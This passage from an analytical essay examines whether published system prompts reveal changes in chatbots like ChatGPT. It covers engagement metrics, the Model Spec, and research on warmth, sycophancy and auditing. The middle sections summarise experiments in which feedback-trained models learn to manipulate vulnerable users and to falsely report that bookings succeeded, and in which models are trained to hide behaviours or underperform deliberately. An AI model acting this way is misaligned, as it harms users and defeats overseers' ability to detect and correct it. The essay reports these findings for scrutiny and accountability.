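All three steps reduced the number of invitations to continue, so they count against the suspicion that OpenAI deliberately added offers to lengthen conversations. They don't explain why training kept producing the offers. Raters may prefer replies that end with an offer of help, even if no one at OpenAI was aiming for longer chats.

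A published prompt would have let OpenAI point to the rule when people complained about the offers, and let outsiders check whether the rule was still there in March.

OpenAI has also described a plan to move a behaviour in the other direction, from a prompt into training. When it launched study mode in July 2025, it said that system instructions made ChatGPT guide students with questions, and that this approach could produce inconsistent behaviour. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it learned what worked. As with Claude's prompts, deleting the instructions after that would not mean the behaviour had gone.

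### Return visits as a measure of success

In an August 2025 post on its aims, OpenAI put finishing the user's task above time spent in the product, but also counted return visits as a sign of usefulness. It added that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked".

These aims are compatible, but a product can meet both and still serve a user badly. For example, someone who used to spend 40 minutes with ChatGPT every Sunday planning the week might now open it for five minutes every day to ask whether a friend is angry with them. Their weekly time has fallen from 40 minutes to 35, and they return every day instead of once a week. The product has improved by both measures, but whether the person's life has improved depends on what they are coming back for, which neither measure captures.

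OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem, writing that after the April update it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't describe the change or the new measures in that post or in the release notes. In the picture OpenAI published of the break reminder, the two buttons under the question about taking a break are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither is an obvious way to say yes.

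The post also predates advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI argued then that its goals matched its users' because people it helped would stay subscribed. On 9 February 2026 it began testing adverts on the free and Go plans in the United States, and it later extended them to other countries. A subscriber pays the same however often they use ChatGPT, but someone on a plan with adverts can see more of them by using it more. OpenAI says that it generates answers independently of advertising and optimises them for what is most helpful. Even if it does, the argument that its income depends on satisfied subscribers no longer applies to all users.

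OpenAI cites retention as a reason for some changes in its log. On 21 August 2026, it changed how ChatGPT recommends plugins, which connect the chatbot to other services, so that the ones "people keep using after installation" rank higher. The change is sensible, since people uninstall or ignore tools that don't work. OpenAI gives no comparable reason in any entry on ChatGPT's own personality.

### The "code red" memo

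On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, would have to wait. He wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025).

Competition was the immediate cause of the "code red". Google's Gemini 3 had beaten ChatGPT on several benchmarks the month before, Search Engine Journal reported. Altman wanted better personalisation, speed and reliability, and answers to a wider range of questions. Bloomberg's sources added that he had not specified which fixes came first. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* described daily calls and temporary transfers between teams, and quoted Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on growing the product and making it feel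 "more intuitive and personal".

Altman reportedly also called for better use of user signals, though this detail is less well supported than the list of priorities. The phrase is vague and could refer to thumbs ratings, the topics people ask about or whether they come back. If it meant training more heavily on ratings, OpenAI would have been returning to a kind of signal that it had partly blamed for the flattery in April. Noticing that people abandon slow replies would be little cause for concern. No later release note describes a change to the reward signals.

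The memo's timing is awkward for OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* discussed it alongside months of criticism and legal trouble over ChatGPT's safeguards weakening during conversations with vulnerable people. Turley's "Code Orange" in October had already included a target for daily users. Making ChatGPT feel more personal could conflict with the work on emotional reliance that OpenAI had just announced, although making it faster and more accurate would not.

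Few of the changes that followed can be confidently traced to the memo. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, and 9to5Mac has described it as the "code red" model. Ten days is too short for the memo to have shaped much of its training, so it more likely affected the release date. On 19 December OpenAI added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, but it had already announced in November that it was experimenting with such controls. The personality update of 22 January fits the timing better. OpenAI didn't mention the memo, Google or a growth target in any of these entries, so the leaked memo is a better source than the release notes on what the company was trying to achieve that winter.

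### The Model Spec

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since. It publishes the text with a change log, so people can compare versions as they can with Claude's prompts. Unlike a system prompt, the Spec is mainly for people to read, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains.

Two revisions to the Model Spec in autumn 2025 deal with engagement and dependence. On 12 September OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives", which it summarises as a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". On 27 October it added "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot, with examples covering emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. OpenAI placed this section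 at the "root" level, the highest in the Spec, so in principle neither users nor developers can switch it off. The revisions of December 2025 and August 2026 added guidance on teenagers, including how ChatGPT should handle relationship-like conversations with them.

Outsiders can test the commitment on real-world ties by having simulated lonely users talk to ChatGPT, much as Anthropic tests Claude. They can't test the commitment on time-on-site this way because it concerns OpenAI's purposes. OpenAI itself describes such commitments as going "beyond directly measurable model behavior". OpenAI also gets to decide which extra time is "non-beneficial" to the user. The summary mentions time and revenue but not return visits, the measure that reportedly favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o.

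OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This would be fairly easy to check if the system prompts were public, but for now people have to rely on extracted copies or on OpenAI's word.

### Why the Spec is not a record of training

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It describes the behaviour the company wants and leaves out the training method, which may change while the aim stays the same. It covers only the model, not memory, monitoring or the other parts of the product.

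OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully match the Model Spec. Training may not yet reflect a recent revision. It may also accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, as in April 2025, when it made a model sycophantic even though the Spec already discouraged sycophancy. No training process covers every situation that users will create. And a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

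The dates of the Model Spec's revisions do not show when ChatGPT's behaviour changed. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models. But it released the model trained to respond better to distress on 3 October 2025, and did not extend the Spec's section on self-harm to delusions and mania until 27 October, more than three weeks later.

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that measure how closely its models follow the Spec. The tests are designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better and believes the progress is real, though it says a small part of the difference comes from judging older models by newer rules. Such tests are good for finding a model that ignores a rule outright, but with only a few examples for each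 statement, they are less likely to catch a habit that appears after weeks of conversation with one person.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It made faithfulness the foundation and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argued that more capable models need judgement for situations that instructions don't cover, and said OpenAI was exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

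That argument has some merit. A list of banned phrases can't anticipate every way of making someone feel guilty for leaving, and a model that understood the point of the rule might avoid them all. But broad values are harder for outsiders to check. If ChatGPT ends a recipe by offering to plan the rest of the week's meals, readers could disagree about whether that shows care or crowds out the person's own agency. The extracted GPT-5 rule was far easier to check, since anyone could search ChatGPT's replies for the phrases it banned.

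## Experiments comparing traits set by prompt and traits set by training

People using ChatGPT see only the combined result of its prompt and its training. Researchers can separate the two by training copies of a model and giving every copy the same questions. They know exactly what they changed, so they can also work out how much of the change someone would notice from reading the prompt. These experiments are less realistic, however, because most of the models are small, none belongs to the current generation of ChatGPT or Claude, and the users are usually simulated.

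### Warmth from training and warmth from a prompt

The most direct comparison comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in Nature. The researchers trained five models, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to be warmer. They collected 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained the models on the rewritten replies.

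To check that training had made the models warmer, the researchers used a score that estimates whether a text sounds more like a friend or mentor than a stranger or examiner. Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data, and human raters also found the trained models warmer.

They then tested the original and warm models on questions with checkable answers. The warm models' error rates were higher on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods, and 4.9 on trivia. For example, when asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, the warm Llama-70b replied that it was glad the user had asked and that many such foods "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients".

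After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. If an original model got 20 answers in 100 wrong, its warm version would get about 27 wrong. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average is a better guide to an ordinary question. The gap was larger when the user said they were sad (11.9 points) or suggested a wrong answer (11 points).

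Common tests of ability would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on maths and on a broad multiple-choice exam, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the exam. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points.

To compare training with prompting, Ibrahim and colleagues gave Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o a system prompt asking for warmth, without training them to be warm. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the prompt's wording. The prompt instructs the model to talk like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate feelings and say "we" where appropriate. It ends with an instruction to change only the model's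 style.

Setting the trait by prompt also raised errors, but by less than training did, and less consistently across models and tasks. The increases were largest when users stated a wrong belief, reaching 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

If a company had made its chatbot warmer with this prompt, a public log would have shown the full change. But the wording doesn't mention accuracy, and the line about changing only the style might have reassured readers. To find the extra errors, they would have had to run the old and new prompts on the same questions, as The New York Times did with Grok's. If the company had used training instead, the prompt log would not have shown the change, and the effect would probably have been larger.

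I would not conclude from this that prompts are always the weaker tool.

One method may have made the models less warm than the other, which could explain part of the difference. In Anthropic's own tests, a long and specific prompt prevented most failures in conversations about self-harm, which is also evidence against attributing the difference to the method itself.

The experiment represents small companion apps better than it represents ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many developers of such apps to use simple training like that in the experiment, whereas large companies may use more sophisticated methods. They also note that messages combining sadness, a personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare in practice. But the conversations were real, and GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI had problems with flattery.

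### Whether warmth caused the errors

Further training can damage a model whatever the new material is. To rule this out, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower, so training itself didn't seem to be the problem.

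Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) that this control isn't enough, and that researchers also need a model trained on the unaltered replies. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models with about 8 billion weights each. The table gives scores averaged across the three models on three of the question sets that both teams used.

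| Questions | Before training | Trained on unchanged replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the unchanged replies lowered the scores as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between casual multi-turn conversations and single factual questions, not warmth.

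Shi and colleagues' result is important, but it doesn't refute the Nature paper. They tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers and found that warmth training hardly changed most models' scores on a multiple-choice exam. The one model that did badly on that exam was the smallest, the same size as the models Shi and colleagues trained. Any retraining may harm small models more. The sycophancy test had little room to show harm either, because Llama resisted the user's opinion only 3.7% of the time before any training.

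Shi and colleagues also trained the models on a smaller set of 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests. In one version every reply was warm. In the other the tone suited the subject, so that maths answers were direct and only emotional support was warm. All three models scored lower with the all-warm version than with the other on an honesty test, which checks whether a model's answers under pressure contradict the beliefs it otherwise expresses. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27 with the all-warm version and to 0.42 with the other. However, with the larger set of conversations, the warm models had done better on this test than models trained on unchanged replies, so the evidence on honesty is mixed.

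The cold control also leaves some uncertainty. Warm and cold models learned from the same conversations, so the gap between them must come from how GPT-4o rewrote the replies. But a cold style might itself reduce errors and hide some of the damage the training caused. Warmth probably causes some of the errors in the larger models, though perhaps not the full 7.43 points.

On either account, a model becomes less accurate while its prompt stays the same, so the dispute matters less to someone relying on a prompt log. If Shi and colleagues are right, a company could retrain its chatbot without intending to change its personality, truthfully say so in its release notes, and still make the chatbot less reliable.

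They also tested prompts alone, on GPT-4o-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The warm prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%, a bigger drop than warmth training caused on average in the Nature paper. It cut Llama's medical reasoning score from 43% to 22% but raised its maths score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt encouraged it to reason. A different prompt, which asked for warmth with emotional content and directness with facts, gave GPT-4o-mini its best trivia score. A published prompt would let readers see which of these two instructions a company had chosen.

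### Training on thumbs-ups

In training, a company is more likely to reward whatever replies users approve of than to rewrite thousands of replies just to make them warmer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with simulated user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, about five months before OpenAI withdrew an update trained partly on real ones.

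"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and others wanted help booking a flight. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the first group. In the booking task, the software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

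In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from details about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as before training.

An outsider would be unlikely to catch this. A tester who played 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance of including none of the vulnerable 2%. Reading the prompt would not help, since the behaviour came entirely from the ratings.

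The obvious precautions were not very effective. When Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, the model did better on the standard tests but was still harmful in the therapy conversations. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began talking users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

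Unlike real users, the vulnerable 2% of simulated users came with descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, although the model could still target them when the descriptions didn't say so directly. A consumer product's memory feature could supply similar clues over time. But real users' ratings are much noisier than simulated ones, and nobody has shown that a deployed chatbot learned to target people in this way.

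According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are more common among the highest-scoring replies than among the model's replies overall. Suppose a model writes 100 replies to someone with a bad business plan, and 30 of them flatter the person. Training towards high scores will produce more flattery if 5 of the 10 best-scoring replies are flattering, and less if only 1 is.

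The paper reports that this kind of imbalance predicted which way a model changed, across various models and datasets. A company could therefore check for the problem before training by sampling replies and scoring them. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT without its reward signals.

### Training to win customers, votes and likes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition instead of ratings. El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with short biographies, including film characters such as Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz. Each audience member read two competing messages and chose a product to buy, a candidate to vote for, or a post to like.

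In the simpler form of training, the model learned from the message that most of the audience preferred. In another form, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the models' messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives some of the results for text feedback. Gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate against the untrained model.

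| Task and model | Gain in wins | Harm counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Figures not in the source | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Figures not in the source | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Figures not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% |
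| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Figures not in the source | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deceptive or unsupported claims became more common in five of the six cases. Populist language in the election messages also increased for both models, as did encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts.

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024, so most posts still contained none. Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different forms of training. The model with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in deception.

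The check counted any figure that didn't appear in the source as "disinformation," which is a strong word for that. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave the death toll as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. The sales check was closer to the ordinary meaning of deception. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

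El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again learned to win, and misrepresentation and populism again rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Unsupported figures in election messages didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect of competition on honesty therefore depends a good deal on what the audience likes.

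In a test with 38 people, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same rate as with the simulated customers. This supports the simulation's results on which pitch people choose, but the test did not measure how they would feel after buying the watch case.

The prompts instructed the models to be accurate throughout. The social media prompt, which was the same before and after training, instructed the model to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts". If a company had published that prompt, readers would have seen a rule against inventing things but no sign that Qwen broke it almost three times as often after training. An unchanged instruction is therefore weak evidence that a model's behaviour hasn't changed.

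None of the models in this experiment held a conversation, and a like is more similar to a thumbs-up than to a return visit. The experiment doesn't measure retention, because the simulated audience couldn't come back the next day. Chai measured retention with real users. A company with usage logs could measure both retention and honesty in the same chatbot to find out whether the versions that bring people back are also less honest.

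### What different kinds of access reveal

If a company trains a trait into a model without describing it, someone might still find it by investigating the model. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They took a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward signal, trained it to conceal this aim, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong without telling them about the aim. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites an exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which access to models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

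People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to examine. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to admit to it. One behaviour was always flattering the user. Another, labelled "Emotional Bond", was steering conversations so that the user would become attached.

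The agent could always chat with the model, and in most trials it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each tool. The results varied a good deal with the kind of access:

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model and set its system prompt | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
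| Also have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Also write the beginning of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Also read transcripts from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Also steer the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods relied on a second model to generate many varied inputs, and without it they did no better than plain chat. Tools for looking inside the model under investigation helped with some of the easier cases but did worse than the best methods that used only its inputs and outputs. With the models that were hardest to investigate, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

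Someone using the ChatGPT or Claude app has less access than any row of the table describes. They can chat, and perhaps add custom instructions, but they can't replace the system prompt or write the start of the chatbot's reply. A published prompt would help them a little, because they could rule out traits that the company had openly asked for.

The results are fairly encouraging for the traits that matter most here. The agent reliably found flattery and attempts to create attachment by chatting with the models in the ordinary way, because the models showed these traits in everyday replies. If a company trained a chatbot to win people's affection, its users would almost certainly be able to see this in their conversations.

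Behaviour that depends on the situation was much harder to find. With ordinary chat, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 attempts. It rarely identified the models that gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. When the agent could make these models write the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts on the easier versions. A chatbot that was clingy only with lonely people would be a similar case, but app users can't make it write the user's messages.

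The agent also had advantages that outsiders lack. It could take for granted that every model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often it would have reported one in a model that had none. Training that adds a single odd behaviour may leave clearer traces than a commercial company's long and varied training. On the other hand, there is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has trained a chatbot to conceal its closing offers, which anyone can read at the end of a reply.

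In the exercise by Marks and colleagues, studying the model could reveal the hidden aim because the aim belonged to the model. The same method can't show why a company released one version over another.

### Detecting an unannounced change

Knowing when a chatbot changed might be enough for outsiders, since they could then check the date against the company's log. Several groups have built tools to detect such changes, mostly for APIs.

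Some APIs return the probability that the model gave to each word it wrote. If a model stays the same, these probabilities should stay nearly the same for a fixed prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a system that checked 189 API services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The method costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for an earlier one.

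The researchers asked some providers to confirm the changes. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Outsiders could date a change from the alarm, but they still depended on the company to explain it.

Consumer apps don't display these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which mentions Grok's altered prompts as a reason for such work, offers a method that needs only the model's written output. It looks for prompts where a tiny change to the model greatly alters how often it gives each answer, then sends those prompts repeatedly and compares the answers over time. In tests, this cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method of its kind.

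Using this test on ChatGPT or Claude would be harder because it is so sensitive that almost anything could trigger it, including memory, a router, or today's date if the app adds it to the instructions. A tester would need new accounts with optional features switched off, and enough of them to notice when an A/B test had put some in a different group. They would then have good evidence that something had changed, but not which layer. If the change log had no entry near when the change appeared, they could at least ask the company about it.

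Companies could make this much easier. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an API and found that none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it tested for safety. OpenAI scored highest on their scale for disclosing changes, with 23 points out of 37. Of the other companies discussed here, Anthropic came next with 20, then xAI with 15. DeepSeek served several successive versions of its model under the same name, "deepseek-chat". Small differences between companies' scores don't mean much because one person did the scoring, although a colleague checked the evidence.

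Abraham and Bucknall count an unannounced edit to a system prompt as a silent update, but they didn't assess the prompts themselves because outsiders generally can't inspect the ones in use. They also found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or ban competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it, so a researcher may need legal advice before setting up one of these alarms.

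## Rules and ratings that count a published prompt as disclosure

Outsiders who notice an unannounced change can't make the company answer questions about it, but a government agency that is buying a chatbot has more leverage. Since July 2025, vendors to the US government have been able to offer a system prompt as evidence that they are being open.

### The order on "woke AI" and the budget office's guidance

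President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

A vendor can show that it has been open about such judgements by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. Because the list ends in "or", OpenAI could presumably submit its already public Model Spec without disclosing ChatGPT's prompt. Trump also told the officials who would write the guidance to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

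Earlier that month, xAI had published an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Under the exception for openness, a vendor could argue that such a line is acceptable because users can read it, even though the same line in a secret prompt would break the rule. An instruction to "keep it engaging" would not need disclosing, since it isn't ideological.

In December, Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office, issued guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It told agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, help for users, and a way to send feedback, which can be a general inbox. The large AI companies already publish nearly all of this, so they can meet the minimum without disclosing anything new.

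System prompts appear only in a second tier of information, which agencies can request if they decide they need more. Vought oddly lists them under "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities". The same tier covers training that affects factual accuracy, the outputs that filters block, and the results of bias tests. If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency can also ask about any prompts, classifiers or fine-tuning that the vendor added. An agency that requested all this would learn about more of what shapes a chatbot's answers than people can learn from Claude's or Grok's published prompts.

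The public might learn nothing from these documents, because vendors give them to the agency and neither side has to publish them. The documents can also go out of date, because Vought asks agencies only to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### Notice of changes to a model the government has bought

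The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has drafted contract terms that address changes more directly. Under the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a contractor would have seven days to report any change it found had materially increased bias or weakened safeguards. The notice would have to give the purpose of the change, which companies' public logs often leave out, as well as the evaluation method and any new trade-offs.

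The March draft would also have given agencies better ways to check changes themselves. Before a major replacement, contractors would have had to make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days, so staff could ask both the same questions. Agencies could have run automated tests on the deployed product at any time, and the system would have had to explain why it routed a request to a particular model. But the government would have had to keep contractors' confidential documents secret unless the law required their release.

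On 17 June, GSA published a revised draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), asking for comments before it took further action. According to a law firm's summary, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), contractors would now have to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes and immediate notice of emergency ones. The revised draft keeps the seven-day rule.

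The lawyers' list of what each notice must contain includes trade-offs and ways to undo the change. It doesn't include the purpose of the change, so GSA may have dropped that requirement. The new draft also lets contractors withhold trade secrets, and a vendor could claim that its system prompt is one.

If these terms had covered ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to give a 30-day warning by 25 March, because it began releasing its flattering GPT-4o update on 24 April. But the company expected the changes to be fairly subtle and might not have considered them material. The seven-day period would have started on 27 April, when OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and ended on 4 May. OpenAI had published both post-mortems by then. A notice about the milder late-March version would have been more useful, because the release notes never mentioned that version's flattery,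 but OpenAI would have had to decide that it was worse than the previous model.

CGP (2026), which represents government contractors, objects that most of its members use or integrate other companies' models. They can't guarantee that a model is neutral or force its developer to disclose the intermediate steps behind an answer. This is a reasonable objection to placing the duty on contractors, but it doesn't excuse developers from disclosing. GSA added separate terms for developers in its June draft.

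California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An update that makes a chatbot flatter users or contact them more often would not normally qualify.

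### How the Future of Life Institute rates published prompts

The institute, a nonprofit, collects evidence on leading AI companies twice a year and asks independent experts to grade them. One of its 37 indicators is system prompt transparency. A company is fully transparent if it releases the exact prompts it uses, keeps past versions, and explains how and why it made its main design decisions.

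The July 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June. Only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and xAI, get any credit for their system prompts. The entries for the other seven (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) read "No transparency on system prompts for the deployed models."

The entry on xAI contains signs that the company's published prompts were out of date, but the institute draws no conclusion from them. The institute still credits xAI with "regularly" releasing its prompts, but dates the last update to December 2025. That update is dated November on the company's GitHub page. On either date, the prompts were at least five months old when the institute finished collecting evidence. The institute was reviewing Grok 4.1, but the entry lists the same five sets of prompts as the previous edition, and none is labelled as Grok 4.1's.

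The institute handles partial publication better. It notes that Anthropic's prompts don't apply to the API and still lack the descriptions of Claude's tools that Willison found missing in 2025. Months later, Anthropic added a notice that the published text applies only to some chats with web search off, which the institute could not have known.

The institute also counts the updates Anthropic has published for each Claude model. The count is useful for spotting an abandoned archive, but it doesn't show what changed. It would rise by one whether a new version added or deleted a rule against encouraging people to keep talking. The entry also doesn't assess whether Anthropic explains its edits, although that is part of the indicator's definition.

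Reviewers give each company one grade for information sharing, based on ten indicators they can weight as they like, with no separate score for prompts. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, a company that fell from an A to an F on prompts alone would lose 0.4 points on a four-point scale, slightly more than the gap between a B and a B−.

xAI's grade for information sharing fell from a C in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a D in July. Reviewers may have noticed the old prompts, but xAI had also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time, which counts under another of the ten indicators. Over the same period Google DeepMind rose from a C to a B− without publishing any prompts. A reader who saw only the grades would probably guess wrongly which of the two companies publishes them.

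A neighbouring indicator covers documents about how companies want their models to behave, which are more closely tied to training than system prompts are. It has a long entry for OpenAI's Model Spec, whereas OpenAI's prompts get one line. Anthropic gets credit for the constitution it uses to train Claude, which it rewrote in January 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version removes helpfulness from Claude's core values to avoid sycophancy. Someone had also extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic. Anthropic had used the document in training, so it is a kind of text that prompt archives don't include.

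The institute compares both indicators with a measure in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to give the EU's AI Office a report describing how they intend a model to behave. The description must include the model's principles, how it should rank them, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. Unlike vendors under Trump's order, signatories can't choose one item from the list. OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed the chapter containing this measure, so European officials may read prompts that these companies don't show the public.

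### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent orders asking directly about engagement to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used a power that lets it study an industry without investigating a specific offence. Anthropic did not receive an order.

The FTC's template *Order to File a Special Report* covers "AI companion" products, defined broadly enough to include a general chatbot that offers emotional support or advice. Companies had to describe any features they designed to make chats longer or more frequent, and any that had or were likely to have that effect, whatever the intention. The FTC asked about both a company's reason for a change and its result, which outsiders struggle to tell apart.

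Several of the requests match gaps in the public records of ChatGPT and Grok:

| What the FTC requested | An earlier case where it would help |
|---|---|
| Research on how a product affects the length or frequency of chats, including A/B tests | The test in which users reportedly returned more often to the flattering GPT-4o |
| The thresholds a version had to meet, and the job title of whoever approved it | OpenAI's decision to release that version |
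| Employees' concerns about harm, including Slack messages | The channel where OpenAI staff reportedly discussed sycophancy before the launch |
| The system prompts and other data that customise the most popular characters | Ani's jealousy and affection score |
| How the company makes money from a product, and any link it has drawn between income and use | xAI's reported focus on the seconds users spend talking |

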